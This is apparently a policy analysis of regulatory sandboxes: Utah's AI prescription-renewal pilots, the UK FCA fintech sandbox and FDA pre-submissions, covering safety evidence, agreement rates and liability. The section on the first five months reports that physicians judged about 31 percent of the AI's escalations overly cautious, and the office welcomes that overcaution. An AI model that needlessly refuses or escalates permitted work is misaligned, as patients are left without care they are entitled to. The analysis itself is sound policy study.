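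At least one change loosened the terms. According to an update from about three months after launch on the office's page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office and Doctronic had agreed to narrow the data collection. Doctronic would report core safety measures first, and economic and public health outcomes later. That order is sensible for a small pilot, but it delays the evidence on whether easier renewals help patients, which the state needs to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

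Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026. As the FAQ points out, any continuation requires a decision by the office and is not automatic.

### From ElizaChat to the 2026 pilots

The office's first agreement was with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers to support their mental wellness. The announcement, which TechBuzz News (2024) carried on December 2, mentions commitments to data privacy, good mental health practice and adult supervision in sensitive situations. Dentacor, whose product helps make dental diagnoses from X-rays (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), followed in May 2025, according to GovTech's *Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient*.

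In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's AI can diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams and other topical drugs for it, even for patients with no earlier prescription. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises and care plans for women. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the last two had not yet started. All three could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

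| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew 191 common drugs | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne, start and renew topical drugs |
| Physician review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | Regular sample |
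| Agreement rate required | None stated | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

Accounts differ on how often Nolla's terms require reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, while the office's FAQ gives weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10 percent. The FAQ also states that two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and that the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a case it must refuse or escalate.

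Nolla's 95 percent threshold looks easy to meet, because the company already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its treatment recommendations. The UK's first climate change agreements also set targets close to what companies would have achieved anyway. But physicians can reasonably choose different creams for the same patient, so 95 percent agreement for acne may be as good as 98 percent for renewals. Requiring no missed hard stops probably does more for safety, because it targets the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

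Other terms are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. According to the FAQ, companies piloting AI that diagnoses and treats patients must report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then loses its autonomy, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Patients can also ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour.

The office has also become more demanding about applications. Under its *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant submits a short proposal, then a full one of typically 20 to 50 pages. Outside experts review the full proposal, and the office tries to make the product fail before the parties negotiate the final terms. The office can still accept a promise to add a safeguard later. During a pilot, it expects quarterly public reports comparing how often physicians disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with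 each other. This comparison provides part of a baseline, but it measures agreement rather than harm.

Outside evaluators are the newest addition. According to the FAQ, evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals, while technical auditors and academic health organizations will examine decision logs and test the safeguards of pilots already under way. The state announced the evaluators together with the October pilots, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) lists University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organizations contracted to test tools and report back. The evaluators could help with the office's backlog, since its slides for the medical board mention about 40 new proposals awaiting evaluation.

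Utah's terms have become stricter and more measurable over two years, but the products have also become riskier. A mistaken first prescription can do harm that a wellness app or a second look at an X-ray might not. The stricter safeguards may only offset the added risk.

### Did the ElizaChat agreement shape a law?

In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, a general law on mental health chatbots. It limits what they may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI. If the ElizaChat agreement had led to this law, a deal with one company would have improved the rules for every company that offers these chatbots.

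The evidence for that is thin. The office's FAQ lists H.B. 452 among the laws the office supported, but it doesn't connect the law to ElizaChat's commitments, though both cover privacy. The state announced the agreement in December 2024 and the legislature's 2025 session began the following month, so officials can't have learned much by then from teenagers' experience with the app. They may have learned from the negotiations which protections a chatbot company would accept.

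## What has Utah's prescription pilot shown about safety?

The published results from Doctronic's pilot come from its first phase, when a physician had to check every renewal before the pharmacy received it, so they describe an AI and a physician working together. There is still little evidence on whether the AI can safely work alone, which is what Utah wants to know.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a physician, as Fierce Healthcare reported. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them. For the other 9 percent, the reviewer wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed those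 cases, at least one physician had approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would question about 65 of those recommendations, the second would clear 43 of them, and neither would approve the other 22. The AI would escalate the remaining 280 requests, and physicians would consider 87 of those escalations (31 percent) overly cautious.

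The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor, because only the renewals that the first physician questioned got a second opinion. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved. The second physician overruled the first in 6 percent of all renewals, so if two equally strict physicians had reviewed every renewal, we would expect the second to object alone in another 6 percent. Both would then approve 85 percent of the renewals, only one would approve 12 percent, and neither would approve 3 percent. The AI would therefore score 85 percent if both physicians had to approve, 91 percent if a single physician decided, and 97 percent if approval from either was enough.

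On the same assumption, the two physicians would agree with each other 88 percent of the time. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's slides for the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If the claim holds up, it is a respectable result for a new system.

Whether an AI passes its test could depend on the counting rule. Suppose an AI scores 97 percent under one rule and 91 percent under another. On Legion Health's first 250 requests, it would have a small chance of passing under the first rule and practically none under the second. Doctronic's agreement has no pass mark, so its regulators never had to choose a rule.

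Before these results, the state had cited company data in which the AI matched human doctors in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*. The two figures may measure different tasks, but the lower result with real patients is a good argument for a supervised phase.

### How serious were the disagreements?

Doctronic employed the physicians who reviewed the AI, and the company also analyzed the cases where the physicians disagreed with the AI. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had used a published framework for medical risk to rate these cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

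Less reassuring figures came out in October 2026, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes the data. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, with both physicians disagreeing with the AI.

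If those 13 came from the fewer than 600 completed renewals, they make up at least 2.2 percent, roughly in line with the 3 percent that neither physician endorsed in the first five months. The flags don't show that anyone was harmed, and the first phase is designed to stop such renewals before they reach patients. But the AI would have issued them if it had been working alone.

Fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests led to completed renewals, which is also hard to reconcile with the AI recommending renewal 72 percent of the time. The two figures probably count different things. For instance, patients may have abandoned many requests or asked for drugs that weren't on the list. This matters for safety because some of those patients may have gone without their medicine, and the agreement rate doesn't include them.

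The office has since started an independent review. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are doing it. Volunteers have less reason to be lenient than Doctronic's own staff. But if they judge each case only from what the AI collected, they can't tell what it failed to ask.

### How many cases would be enough?

The table applies the 3/*n* rule of thumb to several sample sizes. The last column is based on 600 completed renewals every nine months, which is slightly faster than the pilot's actual pace.

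| Renewals without serious harm | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that an AI causing 1 harm per 1,000 shows none | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% | 4 months |
| 600 | 0.5% | 55% | 9 months |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% | 19 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero | 37 years |

The original plan was to stop checking every decision after 1,250 patients. If each patient had one renewal and none was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still have been about 1 in 400. At that rate, an AI that renewed a million prescriptions would seriously harm about 2,400 people. A pilot of this size could not have ruled out such a rate, but that is no reason to think the actual rate is anywhere near that high.

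Even these figures are too favorable, because they assume that the AI issued the renewals alone and that someone would have noticed any harm. In the first phase, physicians could stop the AI's mistakes, so a clean record would be partly due to them. A patient whose kidneys slowly fail on an unsuitable dose may never connect the problem with a renewal, in which case Doctronic would have nothing to report.

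Sampling will not fix this in the later phases. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals and makes 10 serious errors. If physicians review a random 10 percent, they have a 35 percent chance of seeing none of the errors. If they review 5 percent, the chance rises to 60 percent.

It takes fewer cases to learn about rare dangers if the AI is tested on simulated patients who should not get a renewal, such as someone on a blood thinner who reports signs of bleeding. Suppose 1 percent of real requests involve such a danger. If the AI catches all of 300 simulated cases, its miss rate is at most about 1 percent by the 3/*n* rule, which implies no more than about 1 missed danger per 10,000 real requests. Establishing the same limit with ordinary renewals would take 30,000 cases. However, simulated cases cover only the dangers their designers think of, and real patients describe their symptoms less clearly.

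Outside security researchers found weaknesses in Doctronic's public chatbot, and the office replied that the pilot's own guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely.

### Why agreement is not safety

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the medical board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to use independently. The organization has an interest in physicians keeping control of prescribing, but its argument is sound.

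An agreement rate counts every disagreement equally, whether or not it could seriously harm a patient. Suppose one AI differs from physicians in 5 cases out of 100, always over whether to wait for a routine blood test. Another differs in only 1 case out of 100, but in that case it renews a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding. The second AI has the higher agreement rate but is far more dangerous.

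The AI and its reviewer can also make the same mistake, because physicians judged the renewals from information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis and the AI had no record of it, both would approve the renewal and the case would count as a success. Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) raised this problem in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a critique in JAMA Internal Medicine. They found nothing in the public materials to show that the AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. In a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic, they noted that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

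Reviewers may also start to trust the AI too much (automation bias), a concern the American College of Physicians has about the pilot. A physician who has just approved fifty sensible renewals may read the next one less carefully. Reviewers would then agree with the AI more often even if it had not improved. One way to check would be to add deliberately wrong recommendations to the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

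The college wants evaluators to measure outcomes more directly by checking whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works worse for historically underserved patients. It opposes any move to autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe.

Finally, the AI that later works alone may differ from the one physicians review. Adam Oskowitz, a co-chief executive of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it overly cautious. If the system approved every request that physicians thought it had escalated unnecessarily, its approval rate would rise from 72 to about 81 percent. The new approvals would include more borderline cases, and the earlier results would provide little evidence about their safety. The office seems to understand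 this. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget.

### The missing health records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) is the office's most careful public analysis of the pilot's risks. In May 2026 the office considered whether to make the AI use patients' full health records. Unlike the prescription history the AI already checks, a health record might reveal failing kidneys, a pregnancy, a reaction to the drug, or a doctor's decision to stop it.

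The memorandum set out three options. Under Option A, the AI could renew a prescription only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician. Under Option B, which the office recommended, Doctronic has to suggest these steps on the first or second visit, but patients can decline both and still get a renewal. Doctronic then records their reasons for declining. Option C would have left the terms unchanged.

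The office's best argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, based on their own records. Requiring Doctronic to use full records would hold the AI to a stricter standard than several services already in use.

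That is the right kind of comparison, but it isn't conclusive. Even according to the memorandum, missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers. A pharmacist or emergency doctor can also talk to the patient in person. Some of Doctronic's users would otherwise have gone to their regular doctor, who has their records, and for them the AI could be worse.

The office also argued that Option A would add little safety, because physicians were already checking every renewal and the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The first reason no longer applies once the AI works alone. The second is doubtful, since the same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before the AI can renew certain blood thinners and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone (a diuretic). Nonalgorithmic points out that the list also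 includes levothyroxine (a thyroid drug) and a heart failure medicine, both of which need blood tests to be used safely.

The office's main objection to Option A was that it would limit access. The office cites an estimate that 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and so may have no useful record to retrieve. But these patients could still have taken the free video appointment. Option A would have turned away only people who could not or would not use either a record or the appointment, and the memorandum does not estimate how many there would be.

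The memorandum's proposals for riskier drugs look more valuable:

- Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, the AI would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new medicines that interact with them, and any recent or planned procedures. A single "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at around day 90, and have a physician's review twice a year after that.
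- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would need a physician's visit at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone would see a physician at day 90 to check their blood pressure and electrolytes.

These protocols supply the AI's rules with information that a prescription history alone lacks. They also address a concern about medicines that need frequent adjustment. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarizes an article that raises this concern but also describes possible benefits in carefully defined settings.

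The office drew up the protocols with clinical experts after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized the drug list. It didn't need data from the pilot to find these problems, and board members could have pointed them out before launch if the state had asked. Other Utah clinicians did review the list and had several drugs removed. So far, the state seems to have learned at least as much about safety from publishing the terms as from patients' treatment under them.

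### Do easier renewals prevent harm?

Supporters argue that the risk of an AI error has to be weighed against the risk of running out of medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed accounts for about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal through Doctronic costs $4 and takes minutes, while a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Omaar adds in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* that broad restrictions block good AI along with bad, and that a supervised trial lets the state learn which renewal steps protect patients and which only cause delay.

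Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, also thinks the idea deserves a serious hearing. Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a March 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, notes that many prescriptions for chronic conditions change little over time and that physicians often handle renewal requests without pay. (Mello is also on the state's advisory group for AI in health care.)

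The case for access is plausible, but the pilot has yet to test it. After three months, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. In early, anecdotal feedback, some users liked having a service in several languages at any hour, and some pharmacists found it convenient. The 125,000 deaths aren't evidence of the pilot's benefits either, since people skip medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but even that share wouldn't establish how many deaths faster renewals prevent.

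To judge whether the service makes people safer overall, the state would need to know how many users would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent would have, and that 1 in 100 of those would have suffered serious harm. The service then prevents 1 serious harm per 1,000 renewals, so it improves safety if the AI causes fewer additional serious harms than that. If only 1 percent would have gone without, the AI would have to cause fewer than 1 per 10,000. The state could get a rough estimate of the share by asking patients what they would have done and comparing gaps in their pharmacy records with those of similar patients.

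Easier renewals can also harm patients even when the AI renews the right drug. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that patients' medical situations have often changed when he sees them after six months. Mello raises a similar concern about preventive care, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If an AI correctly renews a blood pressure pill and the patient skips a visit at which a doctor would have found a tumor, the pilot will count the renewal as a success. The pilot would have to track missed visits and later diagnoses to detect this kind of harm.

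### Who pays for a mistake?

A company has more reason to prevent harm if it has to pay for it. Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when patients are injured. The version of the company's terms of service that the office reviewed in May stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 per renewal, the limit would usually be $200.

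The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over renewals in the pilot, reasoning that the AI was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgment a doctor could be sued for. In a critique published at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that deny the relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration, but they may have finished writing before any change took effect.

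Doctronic's malpractice insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient would be compensated. But insurance pays only when someone can establish liability, and courts have hardly considered that question, as Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the permitted drugs low risk and worries more about "scope creep", in which regulators approve a limited use that soon grows into a much larger one.

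### Where the pilot stands

In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). That looks optimistic given the pilot's low volume. If only completed renewals count toward the 250 that each group of drugs needs, at most two groups could have reached that number by the end of September.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the pilot was still running under an agreement on December 1. That was more than a month after the initial term was due to end, which suggests that the office extended the agreement, unless it counts the 12 months from the January launch rather than from the signing.

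On November 24 the office published a draft law on clinical AI, which it prepared with a state representative for the 2027 session. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of each output before it reaches the patient. Checking only a sample or checking afterward doesn't count, so the later phases of Doctronic's pilot would not meet the definition. An AI that acts without such a review could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement.

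The draft also bars these agreements from waiving malpractice liability. If an AI acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue whoever controls it, including the developer, as they would a health care provider. These provisions closely match the issues in dispute over Doctronic, so they are better evidence of regulatory learning than the chatbot law that followed the ElizaChat agreement. The office describes the text as "not set in stone", and the legislature has not yet considered it.

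## What has the UK financial sandbox changed?

Utah's pilots are too new to show what happens to companies and their customers after a trial ends. The FCA's sandbox has taken applications since June 2016, long enough for economists to compare the companies it admitted with others. The economists have learned much more about those companies' finances than about whether their customers are safer.

### What the FCA offers

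The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) lists five entry criteria. A company must carry out or support financial business in the UK, and its product must be genuinely innovative and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The company must also be ready to start testing the product and need the sandbox to do so. The FCA assigns each successful applicant a case officer, who helps design the test. The company submits a report at the end.

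The FCA can use four legal tools:

- Restricted authorization lets a company carry out regulated business, but only up to the volumes in its test plan.
- A waiver sets aside or changes a rule for the test.
- Individual guidance explains how the FCA interprets a rule for that company's product.
- A no-enforcement letter is a no-action letter that covers the test.

In the first two rounds, the FCA used restricted authorization most often. Most start-ups can't legally serve customers without authorization, so the FCA can insist on legally binding limits, such as a maximum number of customers, before the test begins.

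The FCA gives up fairly little in return. Fahy (2022), in *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation*, interviewed 21 small and medium-sized financial technology companies, 15 of which had been in the sandbox. Some had expected to run tests without meeting the usual requirements and were surprised to learn that the FCA couldn't exempt them from UK or European financial law, let alone from tax or privacy rules. The tests would rarely have been illegal outside the sandbox. The main benefit was that compliance cost less for a small test, and several companies doubted that the process was faster or easier than ordinary authorization.

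Some companies couldn't meet the FCA's requirements even for a small test. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance, for example, often couldn't meet the conditions for becoming an insurer, though they could still sell policies as intermediaries if an established insurer took on the risk. Utah gave Doctronic relief from the rule that blocked it, while the FCA mostly helped companies find a way to comply. The sandbox is therefore less likely than Utah's waivers to reduce the protection people have under existing rules, but it can also change less.

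### Safeguards for each test

Every company needs an exit plan, so that the test can stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. (One early company used its plan because too few customers signed up.) The FCA and the company then agree on further protections for the particular product. The examples below come from the 2017 report and the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), which evaluates the sandbox and the agency's other services for innovative companies.

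| Product | What could go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Money transfers that pass through a digital currency | The money gets lost on the way | The company guarantees a full refund |
| A promise to sell a home within 90 days or lend the owner 95% of its value, interest-free | The company can't fund the loans | The company holds more capital than the rules require |
| Automated financial advice | The advice doesn't suit the customer | A qualified adviser checks it |
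| Bike insurance priced each month on that month's claims | A customer gets an unexpectedly large bill | The company caps the premium |

These terms are more precise than most general rules could be, because each addresses a specific way the product could hurt someone. Refund guarantees and extra capital also mean that the company, rather than its customers, pays for some of its mistakes.

Like the physicians' checks in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, an adviser's checks make it hard to tell how the software would perform alone, even if its record is clean. One company partly solved this by having its software send customers their advice immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had found it suitable. This let the company see what the software would have advised by itself without asking customers to rely on unchecked advice.

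The special terms can end with the test. By 2019, Laka, the bike insurance company, had an unrestricted authorization and was selling on a larger scale. At that stage, a company's customers depend mainly on the ordinary rules and on whatever the company learned during the test.

### Do companies do better after entering?

The main study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that companies raised 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 percent. Entry also had significant positive effects on survival and patenting.

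To limit selection effects, the researchers compared companies already in the sandbox with those yet to enter. The companies entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Because all of them eventually passed the FCA's selection, a difference between early and late entrants can't simply reflect the FCA's preference for better companies.

An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), applied this method to 56 companies. In an average quarter, a company had a 6.1 percent chance of raising capital. Entering the sandbox raised that chance by 3.1 percentage points, or about 50 percent. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. A second comparison, with 158 similar companies that never entered, gave almost the same increase in capital.

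The 15 percent figure shouldn't be taken too literally. If 50 percent more companies raise money and the typical deal stays the same size, total capital should also rise by about 50 percent. The discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers handled the many quarters in which companies raised nothing. They added one to every amount before taking logarithms, and with so many zeros, the percentage depends on whether the amounts are in dollars, thousands or millions. The estimated change in the chance of raising money doesn't depend on the units.

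Cornelli and colleagues think investors respond to sandbox entry because it signals a company's quality and reduces uncertainty about regulation. The effect was larger for small and young companies, which investors find harder to judge, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. Entry also attracted more first-time and foreign investors.

The staggered comparison still leaves one kind of selection effect, because companies choose when to apply. The FCA admits only those ready to test, and a company about to launch a product usually needs money too. Funding could therefore jump around the time of entry even if the sandbox had no effect. The researchers found no unusual rise in funding before entry. This makes it less likely that companies entered when they were already doing better, but they could still have timed their fundraising to coincide with the launch.

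### A study that found no gain

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five groups in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* but reached a different conclusion. They paired each sandbox company with a high-growth start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox companies had more employees and were more likely to raise money, but neither their size nor their fundraising increased significantly after entry. The result held when they compared only early and late entrants, much as Cornelli and colleagues had done. This suggests a selection effect, in which the companies that entered the sandbox were already larger and more likely to raise money.

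The two studies disagree less than they appear to. The fundraising comparison covered only 38 pairs of companies, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 percentage points a quarter to a rise of about 6. An increase of 3.1 points is well within that range. A 50 percent increase is slightly above it, because companies in this sample raised money in about 15 percent of quarters, and half of that is nearly 8 points. The studies also used different data and controlled for companies' characteristics differently. The most reasonable reading of both seems to be that the sandbox gave funding a modest, temporary boost.

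Hellmann and colleagues did find signs that the sandbox affected companies outside it. After a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's other start-ups raised money after a year. They suggest that newcomers can copy a solution that the FCA has already accepted. For instance, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

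This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers tested nine time lags for each of two outcomes, so one or two of the 18 results could reach the weakest level of significance by chance. Companies may also apply to the sandbox just before their industry starts to grow quickly.

If the effect is real, it could reduce risk or increase it. More competition can give customers better products, and copying an approved method may spread its safeguards. But new entrants also bring in new customers, and those firms can copy the method without an FCA case officer or the limits on a sandbox test.

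### Who gets in

The FCA's own evaluation found that 76 percent of the 24 companies that tested products in the first test period were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57 percent of the applicants that the FCA had turned down. With so few companies, the gap isn't statistically significant. Selection would also produce a gap like this, because a company that isn't ready to run a test is less likely to survive.

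Over its first five rounds, the sandbox received 376 applications and accepted 135, or about 36 percent. It has since become much more selective. The FCA's *Theme 4* performance figures give an acceptance rate of 10 percent for 2025/26, when 142 companies applied, so about 14 were accepted. The FCA gives priority to companies that can apply for authorization within three months. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would be even less informative today than in 2019. The funding studies also cover a period when the sandbox was easier to enter, so their results may not apply to the current program.

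Selection probably exaggerates the sandbox's effect on survival, but it could bias a comparison of harm in either direction. The most common reasons for refusal in 2025/26 were that the company didn't need the support (59 percent) and that the product wasn't genuinely innovative (58 percent), and many applications must have been refused for both. A company with a familiar product and good lawyers could be refused for these reasons and still pose less risk to customers than one the FCA admits.

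### Are customers any safer?

None of these studies measured customer complaints, misconduct, financial losses or enforcement action. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers. Hellmann and colleagues studied company size, funding and market entry, and Fahy interviewed companies rather than their customers.

There are still good reasons to think the sandbox prevents some harm. A third of the 32 companies that answered Fahy's questionnaire wanted to join to make sure they complied with the law, twice as many as wanted cheaper, easier or quicker authorization. Several of the companies she interviewed had changed their product or business model after talking to FCA staff. A flaw is easier to fix at that stage than after thousands of people have bought the product. But companies often made these changes so that simpler rules would apply to them, which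 doesn't always make a product safer.

The safeguards also depend on what the company tells the FCA and on whether its staff can spot what is missing. Companies did much of the legal and technical groundwork themselves. One drew up the plan, the test cases and the list of risks for a product with no precedent. Some companies thought that the case officers in later rounds were less experienced, knew less about the law and had less authority to make decisions.

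The sandbox could increase risk by making products look safer than they are. Companies told Fahy that banks, insurers and investors took them more seriously once the FCA had accepted them, sometimes before any testing had begun. Customers might do the same. Critics call this "riskwashing" when the assessment behind the apparent approval is superficial. Fahy found no sign that the FCA's checks were more superficial than those for ordinary authorization, and most companies found them demanding, but she couldn't rule out riskwashing.

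In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA concluded that its work was linked to better outcomes for consumers, but it relied largely on case studies and acknowledged that it couldn't isolate the effect of its support. One of the firmer results was that the FCA decided applications from the average insurance intermediary or payments company in the sandbox about 40 percent faster than standard ones. Even this comparison used small samples and left out the weeks of help that companies received before they applied.

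Some tests did measure benefits to customers. HSBC and Pariti, a start-up, tested an app with automatic saving rules and worked with the FCA's behavioral economists on the design. Customers who used the rules saved about 20 percent more than similar customers outside the trial. Another company sent money from the UK to South Africa at rates 5 to 50 percent better than the best alternative. The savings trial shows that a sandbox test can include a comparison group, but both results measure only how well a product works when nothing goes wrong.

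There is much less evidence on conduct. The 2017 report counts it as a success that every test followed the standard safeguards, but that doesn't show the safeguards worked. In 2019 the FCA described a review of automated recommendations from two companies that had used its separate Advice Unit. The results were mostly good, though the companies needed to improve how they applied the rules on costs and charges. The agency also wrote that it "may monitor complaints volumes", breaches of conduct rules and company failures in future. The 2025/26 figures on innovation cover applications, acceptance rates and reasons for refusal, but not conduct.

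### Why harm is hard to measure

The method that worked for funding won't work as well for harm, because a start-up can raise money before it enters the sandbox but usually has few or no customers, and so no earlier record of harm. Researchers could follow rejected applicants that launched anyway, but the FCA's reasons for rejecting them might also affect their safety. In years when the FCA can't accept every applicant that meets its criteria, choosing among them by lottery would allow a fairer test.

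Even if a lottery decided which companies entered the sandbox, measuring its effect on serious misconduct alone would take a long time. Suppose that 5 percent of new companies commit a serious breach within a few years and that the sandbox halves that rate. Researchers would need about 900 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 14 admissions a year, filling the sandbox group would take more than 60 years. Complaints per customer would be a more practical measure, because complaints are far more common than serious breaches.

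Some financial harm also appears long after a six-month test ends. The wealth management company 1825 used the sandbox to test automated advice for people approaching retirement. A customer who draws on a pension too quickly because of bad advice might not notice the problem for a decade.

### From tests to rules for everyone

Lessons from the sandbox can also protect people who never use a product tested in it. More than a third of the proposals that the FCA accepted in the first five rounds used distributed ledgers, the shared record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies. That experience informed the FCA's draft guidance on which cryptoassets it regulates. More recently, the FCA admitted to the sandbox companies that plan to issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. According to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services*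 (2026), these companies tested how proposed requirements could work in practice, to provide evidence for policy. Testing proposed rules is probably the sandbox's most promising use, because the FCA can find faults in a rule before it binds the whole market.

Fahy warns that regulators may read too much into such tests, which aren't controlled experiments and may not represent the wider market. Companies that volunteer to work closely with a regulator are probably more careful than average. If they can easily follow a proposed rule, the FCA learns that the rule is workable, but not whether it would stop a careless or dishonest company.

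In 2026, 37 percent of applications to the FCA's innovation services involved AI, up from 31 percent the year before. The agency has added two AI programs to its older sandbox. The Supercharged Sandbox provides data, computing power and software for trying out AI products. Its first round drew 132 applications and supported 23 companies. AI Live Testing, which began in late 2025, supports companies as they test AI in real markets.

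In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice drawn from both programs, ordinary supervision and discussions with the industry. Companies that were never in a test can use these lessons, which is an advantage over private advice. But examples of good practice can't show whether AI Live Testing makes customers safer. To find out, the FCA would need to track errors, complaints and losses for each system, both during the test and after wider release, and compare them with those for similar systems outside the program.

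## Does early negotiation with the FDA make medical devices safer?

Companies in the FCA's sandbox and Utah's pilots serve real customers during the trial, whereas a company that makes a pre-submission to the FDA usually has nothing on sale yet and must still pass a marketing review afterwards. The FDA doesn't waive any rules, so the talks are unlikely to leave patients with less protection than the law requires, but it is harder to establish whether they add any protection.

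### How a pre-submission works

The company describes its device, the intended use and its planned application, and asks specific questions, such as whether a planned study follows patients for long enough. The FDA's guidance on the process, *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), recommends at most 7 to 10 questions on no more than four main topics. FDA staff will comment on a study plan, but they won't design the study or review its results in advance. They find that advice works best before testing starts.

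The FDA aims to keep to this timetable, counted from the day it receives a complete request:

- By day 15, it tells the company whether it accepts the request.
- By day 70, it sends written answers. If the company wants a meeting, the answers arrive at least five days beforehand.
- Around day 70 to 75, the two sides meet, normally for an hour.
- Within 15 days of the meeting, the company submits draft minutes, which the FDA can correct.

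The whole exchange can take longer. *Designing a Patient Preference Study on Subcutaneous Medical Devices* describes how Novartis consulted the FDA about a study of patients' preferences. The consultation took about six months from first contact to final advice, with two informal calls before the formal request.

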